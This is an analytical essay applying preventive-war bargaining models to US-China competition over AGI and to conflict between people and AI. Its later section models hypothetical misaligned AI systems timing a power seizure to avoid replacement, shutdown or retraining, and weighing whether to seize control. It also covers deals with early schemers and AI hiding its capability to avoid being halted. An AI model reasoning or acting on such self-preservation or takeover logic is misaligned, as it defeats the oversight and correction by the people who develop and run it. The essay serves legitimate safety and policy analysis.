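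Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse so reliably. A rival would also have to verify that the United States had no other powerful AI hidden somewhere. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. They accept that these would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain an advantage and had hostile intentions.

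Restraint becomes more practical if the laggard expects its weakness to be temporary, because it then has to trust the leader only until it catches up. In the numerical example, this could be as little as six months. But Patell and Guest's proposal covers only threats to a country's survival, so it would do little about the other harms of a bad peace.

The leader could instead make an attack less likely to succeed. Mazarr would combine promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI with efforts to disperse and protect it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends deterring attacks by making the American AI industry more resilient. This would reduce what the laggard could gain by acting now, though it would not slow the laggard's decline.

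Reassurance and protection can conflict, however. Mueller notes that a country cannot both protect its AI from attack as fully as possible and leave it vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Protection also takes years to build. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a rival could sabotage an underground data centre during construction, and that even rumours of such a project could cause alarm. A laggard that had been content to wait might attack if it learned that it would soon be unable to.

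## When is the leader the declining side, and can both sides be declining?

A leader is the declining side when it expects its rival to catch up. Suppose only one country has AGI and another is a year or two from copying it. The leader's advantage is at its peak and will soon shrink. The laggard may have had a strong reason to attack before the breakthrough, but it is now the rising side and would do better to wait.

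### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash drew on three scenarios and judged that war to preserve an AGI monopoly is unlikely, but more likely than war to prevent one. RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the same ranking to preventive attacks in general. Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

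Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which the assessment rests:

1. what kind of shift in power leaders expect;
2. how well the different forms of preventive attack would work;
3. what those attacks would cost;
4. how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, including excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger.

The first three variables suggest why a monopoly might be the more dangerous stage. A government that has AGI can see what it does, while one that fears a rival's future AGI has to guess. Uncertainty about how large and how near the danger is might discourage leaders from taking great risks, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper by Mueller. AGI might also give the leader better weapons and defences, making an attack more likely to succeed, with fewer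 losses. A laggard that attacks before the breakthrough lacks these advantages and faces a stronger opponent. The fourth variable doesn't clearly make either stage more dangerous.

Several things could reverse the ranking. If two countries reached AGI within weeks of each other, neither would have a monopoly to protect. The rival's project might also be harder to stop than the leader's would have been, because the leader may have needed a few enormous data centres, while the rival may need only a stolen copy of the model and enough chips to run it. And if AI projects are as easy to sabotage as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, a laggard could disrupt the leader's with little effort before the breakthrough.

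According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring rapid change and a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first. A lasting advantage makes a rival's breakthrough more frightening to the laggard, but a leader confident of staying ahead has little decline to prevent. Clark takes the study to mean that a country is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes AGI is immensely powerful, but that follows only if the country also doubts that its lead will last.

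### A timeline in three stages

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states before either has a new military technology, while only one has it, and once both do. Chance decides each year whether a state that lacks the technology acquires it. Applied to AGI, with illustrative numbers, the stages might look like this:

| | Before the breakthrough | Only the leader has AGI | Both have AGI |
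|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's win probability | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Laggard's win probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Declining side, looking one stage ahead | Laggard | Leader | Neither |
| Declining side, looking to the last stage | Leader | Leader | Neither |

Which side is declining changes over time, and in the first stage it also depends on how far ahead one looks. The laggard's win probability is about to fall by 30 percentage points, but it will eventually be five points above its present level. One way to combine the short-run and long-run changes is to average win probability over all future years, weighted by the discount factor. With d = 0.9, if the monopoly begins next year and lasts one year, the leader's average is 0.585, slightly below its present 0.60, so the leader is declining on balance. If the monopoly lasts two years, the average is 0.617, so the leader is rising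 on balance.

Even a leader that expects to lose on balance has no reason to attack before the breakthrough, because by waiting it can fight with a 90% chance of winning instead of 60%. It has a reason to attack only when its power peaks.

Suppose the leader now has its monopoly. In Bas and Coe's model, the most the laggard can offer is the whole prize every year until it catches up. After that, the leader keeps p₂ + c, as it would under Powell's rules. If λ is the chance that the laggard catches up in the next year, and war costs each side c, the leader does better to attack when:

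(p₁ − c) + (d / (1 − d)) × λ × (p₁ − p₂ − 2c) > 1

p₁ is the leader's win probability during its monopoly, and p₂ is its win probability once both sides have AGI. With p₁ = 0.90, p₂ = 0.55 and the usual c = 0.05, the leader has a reason to attack if λ, the rate at which the monopoly ends, is above 6.7% a year. At that rate, the monopoly would last fifteen years on average, so a leader in this example could have a reason to attack even if it expected to be alone with AGI for a decade.

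The laggard can foresee all this before the breakthrough. War now is worth 3.5 to it. If the laggard keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most the whole prize each year until the breakthrough. The leader then has a monopoly, and the laggard can expect only 0.5 if the leader attacks at that point, or at most 1.5 if it does not. If only the leader can make the breakthrough, the laggard has a reason to attack when the yearly chance of a breakthrough is above 24% if the leader would attack afterward, and above 36% if it would not.

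The possibility of a later war makes an early war more likely, as Levy argued. Fearon's model lacks this effect because power always shifts towards the same side, and that side has no reason to start a war later. Bas and Coe let power shift first one way and then the other, so each side may want to fight at some point. A laggard that can catch up quickly may be in more danger, because its speed gives the leader a reason to attack while the leader still has a monopoly. If the laggard expects that attack, it has more reason to strike before the leader's breakthrough.

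In this example the leader needs a much smaller risk of decline to justify an attack than the laggard does, which agrees with Burdette and Demelash's ranking. But the result depends on the leader's 90% chance of winning and on low costs of war. Bas and Coe show that a leader has no reason to attack unless its win probability would fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. The fall here is 0.35, so if war cost each side 0.20 a year, the leader would keep the peace even if it were certain that the laggard would catch up next year. A war between nuclear powers would probably cost more than that.

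A smaller attack could still be worthwhile. If each year of monopoly increases the leader's share of the prize by about 0.35, sabotage that reliably delays the laggard by a year is worth up to 0.35 of the prize. Bas and Coe point out that such an attack might have to be repeated, because it reduces the laggard's chance of catching up only for a while.

Bas and Coe's example of an attack by a temporary leader is the Musket Wars among Maori tribes in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. European ships traded muskets to whichever tribe lived near their landing place, and tribes that had just acquired them tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that these attacks were preventive, because more ships would come and the other tribes would soon have muskets too. However, a tribe with the only muskets might also attack because it expected to win, so the wars are weaker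 evidence that expecting to lose a lead causes attacks than that having one does.

War can also come before either side has the technology. Bas and Coe argue that fear of Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967, when none of the countries fighting had a deliverable nuclear weapon. They acknowledge the historical work supporting this view is controversial.

### What erodes a lead in AI?

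Copying is usually easier than inventing. Bas and Coe assume that a state is at least as likely to acquire a technology after its rival has it as before, because it then knows the technology works and can try to steal it. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived. Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that if China were content to follow the United States to AGI, it would make spying on American research a priority.

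Published models and distillation have similar effects. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. If the same lag applied to AGI, λ would be far above 7%. But a country with AGI might not publish it or sell access to it. A rival could not distil the AGI without access to its answers, though theft would still be possible. American companies' defences against distillation have reportedly helped to delay one Chinese flagship model.

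Chips affect how strong the laggard is after copying the leader's AI. If the laggard has the same model but far fewer chips, the leader's win probability might fall only to 0.75, and the leader would then have a reason to attack only if λ is above 33%. American chip restrictions can therefore make the United States less fearful of Chinese imitation, while leaving China weaker in the long run. If China's own chip industry grew enough to replace the chips it cannot buy, the United States would again have much more to lose from imitation.

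A leader may also be slow to use what it has invented. Fearon suggests that AGI's most important military effects may depend on which country best uses it to make its defence industry more efficient. That would require solving political and organisational problems, and he thinks success would depend more on a country's society and government than on AGI itself. If the laggard were better at this, the leader's win probability might end up at 0.45, below where it started, and the threshold for λ would then drop to about 5%.

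Slow adoption can also make war less likely, because the leader's power may never reach the peak. If the laggard catches up in six months but armed forces need years to put AGI to use, the leader might rise from 0.60 to 0.63 and then fall to 0.55. That eight-point fall is less than the combined cost of war, so the leader would have no reason to attack. Clark likewise concludes that slow diffusion through the economy and armed forces would lower the risk. A lead that erodes quickly is most dangerous if it has already produced a large military advantage.

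### Watching a rival catch up

A leader doesn't have to attack as soon as it gets a monopoly. In practice, a rival's chance of catching up tends to increase over time, and Bas and Coe show that the leader's reason to attack increases with it. Suppose the laggard's chance of success is 2% in the first year of the monopoly, 4% in the second, 6% in the third and 8% in the fourth. If the threshold for attacking is 6.7%, the leader waits three years and attacks at the start of the fourth. By then there is a 12% chance that the laggard has already succeeded and the leader has missed its opportunity to prevent it. Bas and Coe think something like this helps explain why the United States let its nuclear monopoly end.

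The laggard therefore has a reason to hide its progress. If the leader could track that progress exactly, it would attack just before the laggard succeeded, but if it saw nothing, it might never be sure enough of the timing to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's argument, by contrast, secrecy leads to war because the rival doesn't know whether a programme exists. The United States and China each know that the other has an AI programme, but they know much less about how close it is to AGI.

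A laggard that publishes its models could make an attack by the leader more or less likely. If the laggard is far from AGI, publishing might prevent an attack by showing how little it has achieved, but if it is close, publishing would help the leader decide when to attack. Once governments understand this, a laggard that suddenly stops publishing may look as if it is about to catch up.

### Can both sides be declining?

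If there are only two sides, their win probabilities add up to 1, so one side's chance falls only when the other's rises by the same amount. Two governments that agree on what the balance is today and what it will be in five years therefore can't both expect to decline over that period. They can both believe they are declining only if they disagree about the balance or look at different dates.

The two governments may disagree about which side is declining because they measure power differently. In the earlier example, the laggard was losing ground in AI but gaining in industrial capacity, so which side was declining depended on AI's weight in total power. If the laggard's government gives AI a weight of 75%, it expects its own share of power to fall from 38% to 30%. If the leader's government gives AI a weight of 25%, it expects its own share to fall from 54% to 50%. Both accept the same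 figures for AI and industry, but each gives more weight to the field in which it is losing ground.

The United States and China could both be declining, because each could be losing an AI race that it considers decisive. In late 2026, an American official could worry about the shrinking gap in published AI test scores, while a Chinese official could worry about the new limits on renting computing power. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have described five separate AI races between the two countries. Jackson's paper for RAND takes up this idea of related but distinct races, which include one to develop AGI, one to turn AI into military power and one to adopt it throughout the economy.

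Two governments can also both expect to decline if they agree on every number but plan for different dates. In the first stage of the timeline, a laggard that looks only to the next stage expects to fall from 0.40 to 0.10, while a leader that looks to the last stage expects to fall from 0.60 to 0.55. This kind of mutual decline is less dangerous at first because the leader is still better off waiting for its peak. If the two sides instead disagree about what counts as power, both may have a reason to attack at the same time.

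Officials in the same government may disagree about how much time they have. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how long they thought the government had to act. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

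Or both sides may simply be pessimistic. Suppose they agree that each would have an even chance of winning today, but each expects its own chance to fall to 40% next year. The two forecasts add up to 80%, so at least one is wrong. Under Fearon's rules, a side with an even chance has a reason to attack if it expects that chance to fall by more than about 6 percentage points, so both sides have a reason to attack. Ordinarily, the rising side can try to prevent an attack by offering concessions. Here neither side thinks it is rising, so neither sees why it should be the one to make them.

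Both governments would want to freeze the balance at 50:50, since each expects its own position to worsen. But each would expect the other to break the agreement once its rival grew stronger. Either government could reassure its rival by showing why it expected to decline, but the rival would learn from that evidence that it could soon demand more.

Mutual pessimism about the future is different from both sides overestimating their chances today, which can cause war even if nobody expects the balance to change. The two can occur together. Each of two rival governments might think it would probably win now and probably lose later.

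Two countries can also both become less safe without either declining relative to the other. Rendall and colleagues note fears that AI could favour attackers over defenders. If this affected both sides equally, the balance between them would not change, but each would have more to fear from a surprise attack. The main danger would then be a preemptive attack in a crisis, which could happen even if the fears about the technology were unjustified.

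### What this means for stability

Some disagreements would disappear if both sides knew more. In her chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long and ambiguous period before AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable because rivals would share expectations. Miles Brundage argues in another chapter that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Shared expectations would end mutual pessimism, but they would not help a side that was right to be pessimistic. If the laggard learned for certain that it was about to fall from 0.40 to 0.10, it would have more reason to attack.

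More doubt about AGI's military value, however, could calm both sides. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that make decisive victories so hard in major wars today. If policymakers agreed, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely, because the leader would have less to protect and the laggard would have less to fear.

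It is harder to reassure both sides by changing how long the monopoly lasts. Helping the laggard catch up shortens its period of weakness but also brings forward the leader's decline. Slowing the laggard down gives the leader less reason to attack. This prolongs the laggard's weakness but may lower the risk of an attack during that period. If war would already be too damaging for the leader to consider, slowing the laggard down only prolongs its weakness.

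A smaller peak in the leader's win probability would give both sides less reason to attack. If the monopoly raised it to only 0.70 instead of 0.90, with the other numbers in the timeline unchanged, the leader would have a reason to attack only if the laggard had more than a 78% chance of catching up within a year. The laggard would have no reason to attack before the breakthrough if it expected the monopoly to be peaceful. Nuclear weapons that survive any first strike would lower the peak, and so might some of the measures Frelinger and Mueller recommend, which include ways to counter an adversary's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces. Any promise of restraint the leader made would have to hold during the monopoly, when the leader has the best chance of winning and the most to lose by waiting.

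Even so, the two sides might sabotage each other whichever was declining. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The outcome becomes less stable when Root adds repeated rounds, sudden "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and possible preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes growing dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI, which could make both countries worse off however the balance between them changed.

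## Between people and AI systems, which side is declining?

People are much stronger than AI today, but they will lose power relative to AI in general if it keeps improving. A particular AI system may also be losing power, because its developer is likely to retrain it or replace it with a better one. That system might therefore have a reason to act early, even though AI in general would have a reason to wait.

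All this applies only to misaligned systems, meaning those whose goals conflict with the ones their developers intended. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner life. Words like "wants" and "expects" can be read the same way here.

### People as the declining side

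In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AI. He considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans, have goals that conflict with ours and can anticipate what others will do. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and the model doesn't cover much stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing by fighting people.

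Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's chance of winning such a conflict to rise. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they could speed up their own development. Goldstein thinks the sudden gains may be among the most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people.

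People therefore hold a shrinking lead. Because of the commitment problem, they couldn't rely on an AI's promise to settle for a modest share of the world's resources, so they have a reason to act preventively, while they can still win. By the same reasoning, the AI, as the rising side, should make concessions and wait, though Goldstein does not draw that conclusion. He notes that a rising power may foresee a preventive attack and strike first, which here would be a preemptive attack by the AI.

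Some compromises would themselves shift the balance of power, as ceding Finland's islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union might have done in 1939. Letting an AI improve itself a little would put it in a better position to demand more, while accepting an off switch would weaken it from then on.

People could also stop developing more powerful AI, which would be less destructive than war. Suppose halting would leave people with 60 and the AI with 10. Continuing would raise the total to 200, but the AI would then be strong enough to take 160 and leave people with 40. Both sides would be better off continuing if people got 80 and the AI got 120. But if the AI can't commit to that split, people do better by halting. Mohseni proves a general version of this result and shows that a binding promise made early enough would prevent the loss from halting.

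An AI that cares somewhat about people does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of Mohseni's worked examples, moderate care made halting more common, because the AI gave people better terms at the start, so they had more to lose by continuing. Halting remained the better choice unless the AI gave nearly all the weight to people's welfare.

### A system that expects its developer to replace it

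*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a system in training that has picked up a goal its developers did not intend. Further training might change the goal, or the company might replace the system with a better one. Either would be a disaster by the standard of the system's current goal, even if AI in general kept getting stronger. The post suggests that such a system would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against its improving odds of success, and that there would be a best time to act.

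Suppose the system would have a 5% chance of seizing power today, and that this chance would rise by five percentage points a year. To find the value of waiting, multiply its chance of success in a given year by the chance that it will still be running with the same goal:

| When the system acts | Chance of success if it is still running | Overall chance, 30% yearly risk of replacement | Overall chance, 60% yearly risk of replacement |
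|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| In one year | 10% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| In two years | 15% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| In three years | 20% | 6.9% | 1.3% |

At the lower risk, the system's best choice is to wait two years. At the higher risk, its abilities grow just as fast but its prospects fall from the start, so its best choice is to act at once, even with a 95% chance of failure. If systems reason this way, the first attempt to seize power may come from a fairly weak AI that people could defeat.

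Others have made similar arguments. A contributor to the forum thread *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* reasons that a weak system has to act before more capable ones with different goals can. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that an AI that helps build better AI guarantees its own replacement. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI comes to see people as a threat to its existence.

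The table assumes that the system gets nothing out of peace. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, instead gives the AI a reward of 1 for every period in which it runs. In each period there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. The AI can remove this risk by seizing control, at a one-off cost of C. If d is the discount factor, the two choices are worth:

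Cooperate = 1 / (1 − d(1 − p))

Seize control = d / (1 − d) − C

Patience makes conflict more likely, as it does with declining states. With a discount factor of d = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 to the AI and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AI loses by seizing control. The AI therefore gains by acting if C is below about 49. With d = 0.9 and the same risk, cooperating is worth 9.2 and seizing control at most 9, so the AI has no reason to act even if C is zero.

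Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds. If failure left the AI with nothing, the patient AI in this example would need a chance of success above about 51%, even with no other losses. A system that values its running time has something to lose, so a weak one would usually do better to keep running than to make an attempt.

Saklakov shows that if an AI would lose nothing by seizing control, people who understand this will shut it down first, so the two sides cannot settle into a stable peace. People can safely keep the AI running only if trying to seize control would leave it worse off.

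### One system, a line of systems or all AI

Suppose today's most capable AI has a 5% chance of defeating people, and that in five years AI will have a 50% chance. Today's system will no longer be running by then, and the 50% will be split between later systems from the same company (30 percentage points) and a competitor's systems (20 points).

| Actor | Chance of winning today | Chance in five years | Trajectory |
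|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 50% | Declining |
| Today's system alone | 5% | 0% | Declining |
| The company's line of systems | 5% | 30% | Rising |
| AI in general | 5% | 50% | Rising |

People and today's AI system can both decline by losing power to later systems, even if they agree about the balance of power.

The line of systems counts as a single actor only if its members want the same things. Leaving aside any downsides, today's system does better to wait if it values a victory by its successors more than a sixth as much as its own, and better to act if it values one less than that.

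Goldstein means his analysis to cover a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents and a government of different AIs, and he thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents. This is reasonable when asking whether war is possible, but it doesn't distinguish systems that will still exist after the power shift from those that won't.

It's hard to know whether successors would share a system's goals. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris say they think two misaligned systems are unlikely to have the same goals if training produces them more or less at random, and that a system that cares only about itself would gain nothing from a successor that also cares only about itself. Developers could make shared goals even less likely by changing the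 training data between generations. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on LessWrong, early and later AIs probably wouldn't have much more in common with each other than early AIs have with people.

People are not a single actor either. A government that halted AI development alone might fall behind a rival state, and it may fear that state more than AI. Mohseni also works through an example in which a small group controls something AI depends on, such as chips. That group stays at least as well off as before AI until the AI hardly needs the group, while everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

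### Deals with a system that is too weak to win

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris agree that an early misaligned system should expect more capable ones to make it obsolete, but they conclude that it has a reason to make a deal rather than attack. They are considering systems with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. They think such a system can't rely on a later AI to share its goals or reward it for its help, whereas people already exist and can negotiate with it.

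A system that has a 1% chance of seizing power, and would otherwise get nothing, should accept any certain payment worth more than 1% of what it would get by succeeding. People might pay much more than that for help making later systems safe. Redwood Research suggests donating to a foundation whose trustees would look after the system's interests. In return, the system would reveal that it was misaligned and stop undermining safety research.

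People are the rising side relative to this one system, so their promises are the ones that are hard to believe. Once the system has helped them, or they have replaced it, it cannot make them keep those promises. If it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that they will, they have to offer more than 10% instead of more than 1%. The Redwood paper describes this as the central obstacle but expresses tentative optimism about overcoming it.

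*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists further obstacles. The system cannot own property or enforce a contract, and its developers could deceive it about whether the offer is real. An AI company has no authority to promise a share of the future on humanity's behalf, and it may be years before people can check whether the system did its best work. For these reasons, the post favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, such as an immediate payment for evidence of misalignment. There may also be little time to make a deal, because if progress is very fast, a system could go from being too weak to be worth paying to being so strong that it would not accept.

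### How far does the comparison with a declining state hold?

A state that fears decline usually has fairly lasting interests, but an AI system may act as if it had different goals in different conversations or at different times. It might then have no steady preference between acting now and later, and so no preventive motive in the usual sense. It might still be able to make a simple deal. According to the same LessWrong post, this requires at least that the system behave better when people offer it something and respond to whether they keep their word.

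Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about how AI systems would behave. One thought that AI was very unlikely to have fixed goals, and so would not rebel to protect them. Another expected some of the first systems capable of seizing power to act too early and others to wait too long. A third replied that any system with more than about a 5% chance of success would probably be quite rational.

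A weak system might also have better options than force. Another reader pointed out that it could trade, ask for legal rights or publish arguments for its values. Those arguments might keep influencing people even after its developer had deleted it. A system with falling prospects would then have reason to act soon, but not necessarily to attack.

These arguments are about hypothetical systems, and none shows that a real AI has reasoned its way to a preventive motive. They are weaker evidence than the records of what German and Japanese leaders said before going to war.

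### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes dealing with the power shift directly, by limiting how fast AI improves and preventing it from improving itself. This would give people less reason to act preventively, but it could give a single system more reason to do so. In the earlier table, a limit that held the system's chance of success at 5% would remove its reason to wait, unless its developer also stopped replacing it. A limit on progress might therefore work better with a promise to preserve old systems or pay them for cooperating.

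Goldstein also wants better measurement of AI capabilities, so that the two sides are less likely to disagree about who would win. But Mohseni points out that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one might have a reason to appear less capable than it is. Mohseni therefore recommends not basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

Another proposal, from Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, is to make peace more valuable through trade by giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Mohseni objects that trade protects people only while AI needs something from them. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and the AI could produce 95% as much without them. Their cooperation is then worth 5% of its output, so an AI that did not care about them would give them at most 5%. If they could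 also impose losses of 8% in a conflict, it might give them up to 13%. But those losses would shrink as a share of output as the AI became more productive.

Mohseni gives the example of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people. Mohseni accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking what they have.

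Some of Goldstein's other ideas would make a war less destructive without changing who is declining. Wars between states often stay limited because both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as coastlines or the difference between soldiers and civilians. People and AI might share few boundaries. Goldstein suggests creating some, perhaps by giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

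He would also vary the designs of AI systems to make it harder for them to act together. That would weaken AI in general, but it would also make a system's successors less likely to share its goals, giving that system more reason to act before they arrive.

Finally, Goldstein proposes bringing AI systems into democratic institutions, because democracies seldom fight one another. The AI systems could become citizens of existing countries or form a democratic state of their own. Mohseni replies that once people lost their leverage, laws protecting them would need an enforcer strong enough to restrain AI. People would have to be able to trust that enforcer, which would have to be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. Mohseni therefore recommends creating binding commitments while people can still halt AI development, since any terms they negotiate later will reflect the AI's greater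 power.

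## Which claims about who strikes first confuse level with trajectory?

A prediction that China will attack because it is behind, or that the United States will because it is ahead, describes where the two sides stand today. The preventive motive depends on where they expect to stand later. Many published claims about who would strike first leave this out, though a careful reader can often put it back. Five questions help:

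1. Which actors does the claim compare?
2. What does it count as power?
3. Over what period is the balance supposed to change?
4. Whose expectation is it, the attacker's or the writer's?
5. Is it about a side's motive for attacking or its ability to attack successfully?

The claim "China will attack because it is behind in AI" leaves out whether Chinese leaders expect the gap to grow, how soon, and whether an attack would work. A more complete claim is that China's leaders have a reason to attack American AI projects if they expect to lose a lot of power relative to the United States within a few years and an attack could still prevent this.

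The question about ability is needed because a side whose power is so low that it has too little chance of winning has no reason to attack, however steep its decline. Someone who predicts that a very weak country will stay quiet may therefore be right without having considered its prospects.

Some writers also use "behind" as shorthand for "falling behind", which the surrounding text can make clear. Delaney writes that "the gap in capabilities is what counts", which sounds like a claim about level. But he adds that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's, so he is thinking of the future gap too. Frelinger and Mueller avoid this ambiguity. They trace the danger of a race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", whichever state is ahead now.

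### Is China rising or falling behind?

The novelist Herman Wouk spoke of a Thucydidean trap in 1980, when he compared the Cold War to the rivalry between Athens and Sparta. The political scientist Graham Allison, who led the Belfer Center's study of sixteen rivalries, later made "Thucydides Trap" a common label for relations between the United States and China. He argues that the danger arises when "a rising power threatens to displace a ruling power". Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could avoid the trap, and warned him about it again in September.

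Allison treats China as the rising power and the United States as the declining one. Writers on superintelligence often describe the United States as pulling away and China as losing ground. Both views can be right, because Allison is describing overall power over decades, while they are describing AI over a few years.

China's general rise is a reason for it to wait, so it doesn't support the claim that China will strike American data centres before the United States reaches superintelligence. Only an expected loss in AI would give China a reason to strike, and that loss would have to outweigh what China expects to gain elsewhere.

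Allison's formula also leaves open which side attacks. Organski expected the rising challenger to start the war, whereas Thucydides attributed the Peloponnesian War to fear in Sparta, the established power. By the logic of preventive war, if China is gaining in overall power, the United States, rather than China, has the reason to fight soon.

Whether a state counts as rising or declining can depend on which rival it is compared with. Allison's list treats Germany before the First World War as a rising power facing Britain. Joseph Nye, another Harvard political scientist, objected that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power helped cause that war. Lee's count also shows Germany declining relative to Russia, so the case gives little support to a rule about rising powers.

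Some of Allison's critics answer a question about trajectory with a fact about level. Arthur Waldron and Ian Buruma argued in 2017 that China was still far too weak for a war with the United States, citing its inferior armed forces and weaker alliances, among other things. That weakness is a good reason to doubt that China would start a war, but a much poorer reason to expect peace, because a government that fears a growing rival has the most to gain by fighting while the rival is still weak.

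The foreign policy writers Hal Brands and Michael Beckley challenged the trajectory itself in 2021, arguing that China faces stagnation and that a country is most dangerous when a long rise is about to give way to a sharp decline. They think several of Allison's own cases, including Japan's attack on the United States, fit this pattern better than his. The historian Lawrence Freedman, however, thinks China has strong reasons to be patient, because its main interest is its own region and its economic pull there keeps growing. Brands and Beckley use the same logic as Freedman but forecast a different trajectory for China. If they are right, war is still a serious danger, as Allison concluded, but China is the side with the preventive motive.

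Descriptions of China's AI can mix level and trajectory on a single page. *Sharper* (2026), a digest of work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is subtitled "China's AI Rise" and also notes that export controls have put China "at a deficit in compute" (computing power). Both can be true, since a country with less computing power can still be gaining on its rival. But the deficit describes a level, and "rise" may mean only that Chinese AI is better than it used to be, so neither phrase shows whether China is gaining on the United States.

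A summary of an article by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie in the same digest distinguishes more clearly between present and future effects. Chip controls restrict what China can acquire today, while controls on chipmaking equipment would limit what it can produce for years to come. Egan and Nie want both, to "maintain and extend" the American lead. Extending the lead would make China the declining side, while keeping it constant would leave China weak but not declining.

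Anthropic likewise describes both a level and a possible change in its two scenarios for 2028. It complains that lax enforcement of American policy has let Chinese AI efforts "trail closely", and suggests that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted now. Recent estimates put China's lag at seven or eight months, so a 12-24 month lead would mean a real decline for China.

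We can estimate its effect on China's motive with the earlier model, using the crude assumptions that AI alone decides a war, that capability doubles every six months and that only the ratio between the two sides matters. A laggard then has about a 28% chance of winning if it is eight months behind, 20% at twelve months and about 6% at twenty-four. If an eight-month lag will grow to twelve months within a year, war now and the best possible peace are each worth a little over 2.3 to the laggard, so it has almost no reason to prefer either. If the lag will grow to twenty-four months, the best peace is worth only about 1.1, and attacking is clearly better for the laggard.

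Once the lead was locked in, China would no longer be declining by this measure, unless progress sped up. The danger would be greatest earlier, while the lead was still growing and China could still do something about it. Anthropic adds that the opportunity to secure such a lead may not last. If the United States missed it and China caught up, the United States would be the declining side instead.

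### Does a side attack because it is behind?

*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to saying so. It describes a scenario in which a country would choose war rather than "let the nation fall into the grips of totalitarian AI". It then warns that the real world seems to be heading the same way, and its first evidence is that "America currently holds the lead over China in the AI race".

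America's lead is a fact about level, and China has lived with it for years without attacking. In the scenario, the prospect of a rival's control would drive a country to war. The post partly explains how the lead could create that fear when it says that Beijing understands the power superintelligence would bring. The warning holds if Chinese leaders also expect the American lead to last until then and China to be unable to follow. If they thought they could copy an American superintelligence within months, the same lead would give them much less reason to fight.

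Delaney's remark about Russia is harder to assess. He suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, "given that it cannot otherwise compete in AI". This might seem to get the theory backwards, because a country with hardly any advanced AI has little AI capability to lose.

The remark makes more sense if power includes more than AI. Russia is a great power mainly because of its nuclear forces, and its leaders might fear that a rival's superintelligence would make those forces less useful. Russia's inability to compete in AI would then matter because it could not limit its decline by catching up. Levy's account also implies this, since the motive for preventive war strengthens when the alternatives look hopeless.

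Suppose Russia and China would each have a 30% chance of winning a conflict with the United States today, but only a 5% chance if they fell behind American AI. China thinks it has a 20% chance of falling behind, while Russia thinks it is certain to. In the model, a side with these odds has a reason to attack if it thinks its chance of falling behind is above one in three. Russia therefore has a reason to attack and China does not, as Delaney suggests.

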